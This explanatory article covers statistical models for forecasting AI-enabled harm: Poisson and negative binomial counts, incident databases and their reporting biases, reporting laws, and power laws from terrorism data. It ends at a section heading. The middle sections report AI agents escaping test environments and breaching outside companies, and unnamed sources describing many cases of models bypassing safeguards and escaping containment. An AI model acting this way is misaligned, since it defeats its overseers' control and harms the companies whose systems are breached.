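# Statistical models for forecasting the frequency of AI-enabled harmful incidents

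## What is being forecast, and how counts behave

Forecasting the frequency of AI-enabled harm means using records of past events to estimate how often people will use artificial intelligence to defraud, attack or otherwise injure others in a given future period. Such forecasts are established practice in other safety-critical fields but new in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, with most work so far on causes and general patterns. The available models come largely from outside AI, mainly from research on terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud. How well they apply to AI incidents depends on how events come to be recorded and on how much counts vary when the underlying rate stays the same.

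### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, Grok produced antisemitic abuse and praised Adolf Hitler.

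An AI-enabled incident is narrower because it requires that a person used AI to do the harm. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme that allegedly used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to pose as company bosses and lawyers and took nearly $130 million (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud scheme*). No court has ruled on the charges.

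Both definitions have unclear boundaries. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mainly from news articles that volunteers submit, includes near harms, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category, AI hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines both incidents and hazards. As of July 2025 there was still no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD's own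 monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so a forecaster who adds the hazards starts from a total 58% higher.

Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide whether related harms count as one incident or several. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could record this as one incident or as one per family. The deepfake indictment raises the same problem, since prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies.

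### How many, how large, and when

A forecast can estimate the frequency of incidents, their severity, or the time until the next one. A fraud unit deciding how many investigators to hire needs the frequency, meaning the number of cases in a year. An insurer may care more about severity, the size of a single event in deaths, money lost or records exposed, because one very large claim can cost more than hundreds of small ones. A security team that has just repelled an intrusion wants to know when the next will come.

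The indictment adds only one to a yearly count but nearly $130 million to total losses. It can also be dated in more than one way. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, quotes an email from the indictment that reached an employee of a New York investment bank on October 8, 2024, but prosecutors didn't announce the charges until November 5, 2026. A database that uses the date of the news would date this event about two years late.

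### The identity behind every count

Three quantities stand behind any number in an incident database. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or people targeted. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an event which happened ends up in a given record. On average,

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.

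Mengesha and colleagues start from this decomposition, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The last factor is itself a product of the probabilities of six steps. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If 70% of the events that reached each step passed it, only 12% of all events would enter the database.

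Invented figures for a chatbot show why the identity matters. In the starting year, the chatbot has 10 million conversations and one harmful event per 10,000 conversations. That makes 1,000 harmful events, of which a tenth, or 100, are recorded. In every later row, the number of recorded events has doubled.

| What changed | Exposure (conversations) | Harm rate | Harmful events | Reporting probability | Recorded count |
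|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 1 per 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 per 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More dangerous use | 10 million | 2 per 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 per 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All three at once | 30 million | 0.5 per 10,000 | 1,500 | 13.3% | 200 |

When only reporting increased, no more people were harmed. In the bottom row, the chatbot's rate of harm per conversation halved, yet the number of recorded incidents doubled.

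Something like the bottom row seems to have happened. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and other partial sources to estimate that US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm held about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose 1.7 times while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%.

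Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. For the identity to hold, the reporting probability must have risen by a factor of about 3.6. That figure is rough because there are so few entries, and only six of the twelve describe individual people (the rest are safety tests and stories about general patterns). Counting only those six lowers the factor to 1.8. Either way, someone reading only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to people in distress, although by these estimates each conversation was becoming safer.

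Exposure is hard to measure for AI-enabled incidents. An odometer records a car's mileage, but attackers don't disclose their activity, and most of their failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population at risk as the exposure instead of the people fraudsters had actually targeted, and they call that population a rather weak denominator.

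### Chance: the Poisson process

If all three factors stayed put, the count would still differ from one year to the next. The standard description of this bare chance is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given average rate. With an average of λ events per period, the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

and the variance of the count equals its mean. A count that averages 100 therefore has a standard deviation of 10, and a count that averages 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so that chance typically moves the large count by a tenth and the small one by half. The process also fixes the timing. The average gap between events is 1/λ, and the time that has already passed since the last event carries no information about when the next will come.

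Some AI incidents very nearly follow a Poisson process. Abraham and colleagues counted the self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by the month they happened, from July 2014 to February 2025. The monthly mean was 0.62 and the variance 0.75, a ratio of 1.2. A Poisson process with that mean would leave 54% of months without an incident, close to the 57% observed.

If harmful events follow a Poisson process and each is recorded independently with the same probability, the recorded events also follow a Poisson process, with a mean equal to exposure × harm rate × reporting probability. The distribution of recorded counts depends only on this product, so a forecaster cannot separate the three factors from counts alone, however long the series, and needs outside information on at least two of them.

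### From 233 to 362

The AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. To test whether chance could explain the rise, suppose the two counts are independent and come from a Poisson process with the same underlying rate in both years. The best estimate of that rate is the average of the two counts, 297.5. Each count then has a variance of 297.5, so their difference has a variance of 595 and a standard deviation of about 24. The actual difference is 129, or 5.3 standard deviations. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a million pairs of years.

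The recorded rate therefore went up. The test cannot show whether more people used AI, each use did more harm, or more people sent in reports, because any of these would have raised the rate. Both totals are also provisional, since the database's editors are still adding incidents from earlier years.

A record that contains only AI-enabled events gives a similar result. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, lists 27 for 2024 and 80 for 2025. The increase of 53 is again about five standard deviations, although the count nearly tripled here and rose by only 55% in the larger database. By November 17, 2026, the tracker had 177 for that year. Its operators warn that they count published reports, so the totals include only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up.

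### When counts vary more than chance allows

The 5.3 depends on the variance being equal to the mean, but real counts often vary more than that. This excess, called overdispersion, arises when events cluster or when their rate changes over time. For deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues found a spread 1.85 times what a Poisson model allows, even after adjusting for the growing availability of the tools. They attribute it to the subject's tendency to go viral, because one notorious case, such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, can multiply public attention tenfold.

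The choice of what to count can affect the variance more than the events themselves do. The 75 self-driving-car incidents drew 565 media reports, about 7.5 each. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution and each brought exactly that many reports in a single month, the monthly number of reports would have a variance 7.5 times its mean. The ratio would be higher if some incidents drew more reports than others. This is probably why the same paper also gives a variance 12 to 14 times the mean. The larger figure seems to come from counting by report date, while the ratio of 1.2 comes from counting incidents by the date they happened.

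The usual remedy for overdispersion is the negative binomial distribution. It keeps the Poisson process but lets the rate vary at random around its mean μ, which gives the count a variance of

μ + αμ²

where α measures how unsteady the rate is. With α at zero the Poisson process returns. The square root of α is the typical size of the swing in proportion to the mean, so α = 0.02 corresponds to a rate that moves up or down by about 14%.

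In the worked example, if the rate of incidents swings by 14% from year to year for no lasting reason, the standard deviation of the difference between two years rises from 24 to about 64, and the gap of 129 is only about two standard deviations. With the milder spread of the deepfake series, the gap would still be nearly four standard deviations. Two years of data are not enough to determine how large the swings are. Over the longer record, the database stayed below 100 incidents a year until 2022, and the climb from there to 362 looks like growth, whatever caused it.

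### Stationarity, and what a borrowed model brings with it

Every forecast from past data needs some form of stationarity, meaning that past and future come from the same process. A count that climbs by a similar amount each year is not stationary, but its yearly changes may be, and a forecaster can model those. Abraham and colleagues fitted their forecast of the self-driving-car series to the changes from one month to the next. This does not help if the pattern of growth itself changes, because nothing in the earlier data would have revealed that change.

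The mix of reported AI incidents has changed over time. MIT publishes a breakdown of the AI Incident Database in which a language model has sorted every entry by type. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents that someone caused on purpose rose every year, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Submission is voluntary, so part of the shift may reflect changes in what contributors choose to submit. Either way, a model fitted to the 2021 entries would have to predict a different mix of incidents from the one it was fitted to.

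A Poisson process with a constant rate models how many incidents occur and when, but not how large they are. Three families of models add incident size or relax the constant rate.

Power laws describe the severity of events. The chance that an event exceeds size x falls as a fixed power of x, so very large events remain possible. A planner can use such a model to estimate the probability of a loss larger than any on record.

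Escalation curves describe the timing of attacks under the assumption that the gaps between them shrink in a regular way as attacks accumulate. A forecaster can then extrapolate from the first few gaps to later ones.

Self-exciting processes also describe the timing of events, but each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. They suit attacks that come in clusters.

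Anybody can fit one of these formulas to a list of dates or losses, but applying it to AI-enabled incidents assumes that the attackers and records resemble those on which the formula was established. An escalation curve makes sense for a single group that gets better with practice. The entries in an AI incident database come from many unrelated people, and the gaps between incidents would shrink simply because more people had the tools. In a self-exciting model, clusters are supposed to mean that one attack prompted another, but in a database of news stories they may mean that one story prompted journalists to look for more. If large losses are more likely to be recorded than small ones, a fitted power law exaggerates the proportion of large events.

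Forecasters who borrow a model sometimes keep its fitted numbers as well as its formula, because there are too few AI incidents to estimate new ones. This also assumes that people who attack with AI learn, copy one another and do damage at the same pace as the group that supplied the original data.

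## Where AI incident records come from and what they miss

Most public counts of AI incidents come from four records: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, MIT's tracker and a newer list of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each record collects events differently, but all of them include only events that someone has already published an account of. The probability that an incident is recorded therefore depends on what journalists, courts, security firms and AI companies choose to write up, and on who reads those accounts.

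### The AI Incident Database

Work on the AI Incident Database began in late 2018, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor founded the database to give AI a shared record of failures like the one aviation already had. It opened to the public in November 2020.

Anyone can submit a link to an article, a court filing or a company disclosure, and the database stores it as a report. An editor then gives the report a new incident ID if it describes a new event, or adds it to the existing ID if the event is already on file. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 4,743 reports attached to 962 incidents, about five per incident.

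*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules for what counts as an incident, which date from October 1, 2026. An incident requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. AI doesn't count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the event counts as a near harm. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. The database classes general warnings and laboratory demonstrations separately as "issues" or leaves them out.

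Editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true. They record what the sources allege, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of a human editor. It takes news articles from Event Registry, a commercial news feed, and groups those that cover the same event. An AI model then summarizes the event, classifies it as an incident or a hazard, and explains the classification. In mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

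Eight of the 17 newest entries in the total at that time, dated September 12 to 14, were hazards. One was a warning by China's minister of state security, and another was a study of over-reliance on chatbots. Two others covered the same call by the heads of leading AI companies to slow development.

The monitor's front page also carries an undated remark that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. Both could be true if, for example, incident stories rose from 100 to 150 a month while all AI stories rose from 1,000 to 3,000, since the share would fall from 10% to 5%. Dividing by all AI news corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, but the volume of news is a poor proxy for exposure, such as how many people use AI or how many a fraudster targets.

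The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database and adds no events of its own. A language model gives each entry a cause, a type of risk, a risk level under the EU's AI Act and a severity score in 13 categories of harm. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is good enough for broad trends. But the tracker has the same gaps as the database, so finding a trend in both is not independent confirmation.

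### The record of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*AI Hacking Incidents*, at hackingincidents.ai, is the only one of these records limited to attackers who used AI or probably did. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built it over a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, so the entries for 2023 to 2025 come from a search made after the fact (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By November 17, 2026, it listed 289 operations, one per entry: 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026.

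The list includes incidents not usually called hacking, such as romance scams with AI-made pictures. It also includes failed attempts, such as an imitation of the voice of Ferrari's chief executive in July 2024.

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence that attackers used AI in each case. "Confirmed" means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said so based on evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. "Strong" means that a credible security firm inferred it, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" means that the evidence is thin or second-hand. The dataset lists 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected cases. Of these 289 cases, 201 each rely on a single independent publisher.

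The list has 14 confirmed cases for 2024 and 131 for 2025 and 2026 combined. Counting cases of every evidence grade, it has 27 and 257. Both counts grew a little more than ninefold, so weak evidence does not explain the growth. A forecaster who used only confirmed cases would estimate about half as many incidents but nearly the same growth.

### How far the totals differ

| Record | Scope | Method | Latest count |
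|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Editors read submitted reports | IDs up to 1618 by the end of July 2026; 362 incidents for 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software groups articles and labels them | About 17,629 by mid-September 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's entries | A language model classifies them | No separate events |
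| AI Hacking Incidents | Cyberattacks and scams since 2023 with known or suspected AI use | Published reports, graded by evidence | 289 by November 17, 2026; 80 for 2025 |

The OECD total is about 11 times the highest ID in the AI Incident Database, partly because the OECD also counts hazards. Incidents made up 63% of entries in the earlier OECD figures that Mengesha and colleagues used. If that share still held in September, the OECD monitor had about 11,100 incidents, nearly seven times the database's highest ID.

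Much of the remaining difference between databases probably comes from what each one counts as a single event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database has one entry for this, number 1604, dated July 11. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated July 31, covers both the Hugging Face hack and a breach at a second company, Modal. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), dated August 10, adds Anthropic's agents and the reaction in Congress. A third OECD entry, dated September 14 and listed under Israel, covers agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The three OECD entries seem to describe one series of events as new articles came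 out.

The records also use different definitions of an incident. In September 2026 researchers showed that AI assistants could use a flaw in the US state of Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots. The OECD's software labelled this an incident, but under Atherton and McGregor's rules a demonstrated flaw that nobody has exploited is normally an issue rather than an incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, names such conflicting definitions as an obstacle to comparable research.

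Biases that change over time are more serious for forecasting than constant ones, because a record that is always wrong by the same factor preserves the trend.

### One editor and the press of Kosovo

Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incident IDs. Fifteen of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Most involve AI-generated videos or images about its politicians, including fake airport interviews with voters arriving from abroad.

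Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* how a cluster of incidents from Kosovo came to be recorded. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press more closely and then search older coverage for incidents that foreign outlets had ignored. The incidents date from August 2025 to May 2026. Atherton warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harm happens in Kosovo.

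The Kosovo search reversed the trend in political incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April put 16 new IDs in the political group. The closest matching group for May to July has 25, an increase of 56%, but 14 of those came from the Kosovo search. Without them, the group would have 11, nearly a third fewer than in February to April. An analyst unaware of the search could easily have reported a surge in political deepfakes. Atherton had also been searching Balkan news in the earlier period, when nine of the 22 new scam entries came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria.

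Such searches improve the record by adding real events that would otherwise be missing. They also make the count depend on the working hours and interests of very few people. Atherton has signed every roundup on the AI Incident Database's blog since the one for March 2024. If Atherton starts searching another country's press, the count for that country will rise even if incidents there have not become more frequent.

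### Late entries and approximate dates

Only 56 of the 148 IDs from May to July 2026 describe something that happened in those months. The rest are older.

| Date of the event | IDs added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that totals for past years keep changing, and this batch indicates by how much. Stanford HAI published its figure of 362 incidents for 2025 before any of these entries existed, and the 41 additions for that year raise it by 11% in a single quarter. The same quarter added four incidents to 2024, raising that year's 233 by less than 2%. Because the most recent year is always the least complete, late entries make growth look slower than it is, and on this evidence the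 reported rise from 233 to 362 was, if anything, too small.

Forecasters can correct for late entry if they know how the delay is distributed, as epidemiologists routinely do with cases of disease. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of reporting lag, but it measures the time from an incident to the first published report about it. The Kosovo videos would show a short lag on that chart, since the local press probably covered them at once, but they entered the database only after an editor went looking for them. To measure that delay, a forecaster would need the date on which each incident ID was created.

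The event dates also have problems. Of the 144 dated entries in the batch, 18 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about five expected by chance. Most of these are probably placeholders for events whose exact day is unknown. Two are dated January 1, 2020, including a Facebook deepfake that reportedly cost a man in Somerset £140,000. Placeholder dates hardly affect a yearly count, but a model of the gaps between attacks would treat several unrelated events as simultaneous.

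*AI Hacking Incidents* has a similar weakness. Eight of its 27 entries for 2024 concern groups that used ChatGPT. Five are dated February, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly named five state-linked hacking groups, and three are dated October, when OpenAI published another such account. These look like disclosure dates. If they are, two publications by one company account for almost a third of the year's count.

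### What reaches the news

Journalists prefer unusual stories, so the database overrepresents them. It has an entry for an AI-generated picture that misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, during the search for an escaped wolf. It also has entries for two scams in Florida in which fraudsters sent owners AI-made images of their missing dogs and asked for vet's fees. Newspapers rarely report a pensioner losing a few hundred dollars to a voice-cloning scam, although such cases matter more for forecasting fraud.

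Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm to marginalised groups and harm inside private organisations. Our World in Data likewise warns of undercounting in regions with less media coverage. In the Kosovo search, one editor reading a small country's press found 15 incidents in a quarter, which gives a rough sense of how much language matters. Few countries have had such a search.

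The companies that build and use AI systems see far more incidents than journalists do. The AI Incident Database once tried to collect official responses from them, as happens in cybersecurity, but received very few, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. McGregor blames liability law. Anyone who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and a plaintiff's lawyer would demand the company's own records of harms. Companies therefore tend to log user complaints, bugs and model flaws, and avoid the word "incident". In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar suits were pending. McGregor expects such rulings to make companies even warier.

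### Changing rules and doubtful attribution

The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of an incident. Its criteria page describes the rules as adaptive, growing as editors meet new cases. Under the October 2026 version, a coordinated campaign and a single event within it may now each have an ID, provided that both records are useful on their own and well documented. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post or victim, but a fraud ring that would have been one entry in 2025 could still be two or three in 2027.

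Counts can also go down, because editors merge duplicates when they find them and may reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting shows that AI was not involved.

The least certain part of a record is often whether AI was involved. In about a third of the titles from May to July 2026, the editors call the AI element "purported". A blurry video of a politician may be a deepfake, an ordinary edit or real footage, and Atherton and McGregor advise against treating detection software's results alone as fact because the software is unreliable.

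This difficulty will probably grow for cyberattacks, because investigators often infer AI use from code that looks machine-written. As more programmers, including attackers, let AI write their code, more attacks will show these signs, and a rising count may come to reflect a general change in how people write software. *AI Hacking Incidents* partly addresses this by also recording how much of each attack the AI carried out. In 2024, none of the 27 reports described AI doing the attack work itself, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. That share should be less sensitive than the total to changes in how people write code, though it still depends on what investigators choose to describe.

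### Tens of thousands of incidents inside the AI companies

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The behaviour included bypassing safeguards, escaping from closed test environments and hijacking websites. The figure comes from unnamed sources.

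The total is easy to misread because it combines internal tests with real-world events, and successful attempts with failed ones. Some of the tests were red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and the sources expected the total to grow.

A number of this size is plausible. AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, according to Mills, and Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. That experiment was designed so that the model could not finish its task without escaping, so the percentage doesn't apply to testing in general. But a 1.5% rate over a million runs would yield 15,000 incidents.

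These are failures of AI systems, and few if any involve a person using AI to attack somebody. They matter to a forecaster of AI-enabled harm because they bear on the probability that an incident is reported. The AI Incident Database would rightly reject most of them, since it normally excludes errors that occurred only in testing. But if one in a hundred of 20,000 met its definition, that would make 200 incidents, more than half the number it listed for 2025. How many appeared would depend on how much the companies disclosed and whether an editor filed them separately or as one episode. The recorded count for 2026 could therefore stay flat or rise by half with no difference in what the models had done.

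AI companies themselves learn of some events late. A Reuters report that Insurance Journal (2026) carried on August 3 described how OpenAI had only recently discovered breaches by its agents at three other companies, dating back to April. Reuters could not establish how many cases OpenAI was looking into. Correcting for delays by journalists and editors would not have helped a forecaster in May, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the breaches.

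### What the law requires companies to report

Compulsory reporting could fill gaps in voluntary incident records. Three laws now require parts of the AI industry to report incidents, but the reporting thresholds are high and the public will see little of what is reported.

| Law | Duty applies from | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Provider to national market surveillance authority | 15 days, shorter for the gravest cases | No publication required |
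| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No publication required |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developer to the state | 72 hours | Yearly report by a new state office |

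The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to report these incidents. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply first to uses that the Act lists by name, and later to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until they apply, Article 73 will yield few reports or none. A separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models is already in force.

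California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used to train them. These developers must report "critical safety incidents". The term covers injury or death from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Many of the incidents that Mills describes would fall under this exception. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first official figures will come in the state's summary for 2027 at the earliest, without details of individual cases.

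New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and issue yearly reports.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms for AI incidents and open a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary schemes. McGregor supports starting with security incidents because governments already know how to collect reports of them, and expects a hard political fight over terms and thresholds.

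These laws will add little data on AI-enabled crime. The deepfake scheme that prosecutors charged in November 2026 allegedly took nearly $130 million, about an eighth of California's threshold for property damage. The laws also require reports from a model's developer, who may never learn that a fraudster used it. Victims report to police, banks and consumer agencies, whose forms may not include a question about AI.

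## Power-law models of how large attacks and losses get

Planners need to know what share of incidents will be very large, as well as how many will occur. AI incident records are too short to estimate that share directly, so the usual models come from older data on deaths in terrorist attacks and the number of records exposed in data breaches.

### The formula and how to fit it

Under a power law, the probability that an event is at least as large as x is

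P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

for any x above a lower cut-off, x_min. The exponent α sets how quickly large events thin out. If α is 2.4, an event ten times larger is 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer. The ratio is the same between 10 and 100 deaths as between 100 and 1,000.

Few everyday quantities follow a power law. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculate that if heights in the United States did, with roughly the real average, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

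The exponent α also determines whether the average event size is meaningful. When α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. When α is 2 or below, the mean is also infinite. The average of the recorded events then keeps rising as the record grows, because eventually one event is far larger than all the earlier ones.

Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst has to choose where the tail begins. A cut-off that is too low includes events that don't follow the law, and one that is too high discards usable data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) set out what became the standard procedure. For each candidate cut-off, the analyst estimates the exponent from the events above it, then measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance).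 The analyst then chooses the cut-off with the smallest gap.

The estimate of the exponent from n events above the cut-off is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Suppose five attacks killed 10, 12, 15, 25 and 60 people, and the cut-off is 10. The natural logarithms of the ratios of each death toll to the cut-off are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.92 and 1.79, which sum to 3.30, so the estimated power-law exponent α is 1 + 5/3.30, or about 2.5. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.7 for these five attacks, so the estimate is nearly useless. With a thousand attacks and the same α, the standard error would be 0.05.

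Two other distributions often fit such data about as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. In a stretched exponential, the density is proportional to x^(β − 1) × e^(−λx^β), and a β below 1 gives a heavy tail. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can look almost the same as one over the range of the data. To compare two fitted models, the analyst calculates how probable the data are under each, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and checks whether it is further from zero than chance would produce.

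### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset and colleagues applied an early version of this method to a database that the RAND Corporation began and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) later ran. By June 2006 it held over 28,000 attacks, 9,101 of them fatal. The 547 attacks that killed more than 12 people followed a power law with an exponent of 2.38. The exponent was 2.46 for injuries and 2.48 for deaths and injuries combined.

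The exponent differed between kinds of attack. These figures are for deaths and injuries combined:

| Attacks | Exponent | Attacks above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| In OECD countries | 2.02 | 158 |
| Elsewhere | 2.51 | 438 |
| With explosives | 2.52 | 412 |
| With firearms | 2.37 | 744 |
| With fire | 1.9 | 85 |
| With knives | 2.6 | 52 |
| With chemical or biological agents | 1.5 | 19 |

With the exponent for OECD countries, an attack with ten times the casualties is about ten times rarer, compared with about 32 times rarer elsewhere. Attacks in OECD countries were less common, but a larger share of them were severe.

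Models of how often attacks occur did not predict their size. Clauset and colleagues took a regression that predicted the number of attacks from features of a country, such as its income and political institutions, and refitted it to the number of deaths per attack. The largest value it predicted was below 10 deaths, while the deadliest attack observed killed 2,749 people.

For the first thirty years the exponent stayed near 2. After 1998 it rose to about 2.5, probably because the database, which had covered mainly international attacks, began to include domestic ones, which are more often small. A change in editorial rules can therefore shift the exponent as well as the count, and the AI Incident Database has already changed its rules.

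### Why attack sizes might follow a power law

Knowing the mechanism behind the curve would give some reason to trust it beyond the largest attack on record. Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a model in which terrorist cells merge and break up. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) works out the mathematics for a wider family of such models.

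Their model starts with a large, fixed pool of people inclined towards terrorism. Two cells with k and l members merge at a rate proportional to (k × l)^a. When a = 1, the rate is proportional to the number of possible personal links between members of the two cells. Occasionally a cell breaks up into single individuals. Every cell is equally likely to attack, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size.

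Merging moves people into larger cells, collapse returns them to the smallest ones, and the two flows eventually balance. The number of cells of size k is then proportional to k^−(a + 3/2), so a = 1 gives an exponent of 5/2. The estimate from worldwide data is 2.4 ± 0.2. The result doesn't depend on why cells collapse, so the exponent would not change if police broke up more of them.

The other mechanism, from Clauset and colleagues, assumes that the potential severity of a plot grows exponentially with planning time, at rate g, while the state stops plots at a constant rate r. The chance that a plot survives long enough to reach severity x is then x^(−r/g), which is a power law with α = 1 + r/g. If r is slightly larger than g, α is slightly above 2.

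Both mechanisms fit the exponent, but neither has much independent support. Clauset and Wiegel call their own assumptions strong and possibly unrealistic. The merging model also ties the size of an attack to the number of attackers. AI weakens that link, since one fraudster with a voice-cloning tool can call thousands of people. The mechanism based on planning and the risk of detection seems more likely to apply to fraud and hacking.

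Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson (2014), in *Quantitative patterns in drone wars*, found that deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fitted log-normal or exponential distributions better than a power law. Drones carry weapons of a fixed design and mostly target houses or vehicles, so the range of possible damage is narrow. Losses from a type of AI-enabled crime might also fit these distributions better if there is a natural limit on how much each victim can lose.

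### The probability of an attack as large as 11 September

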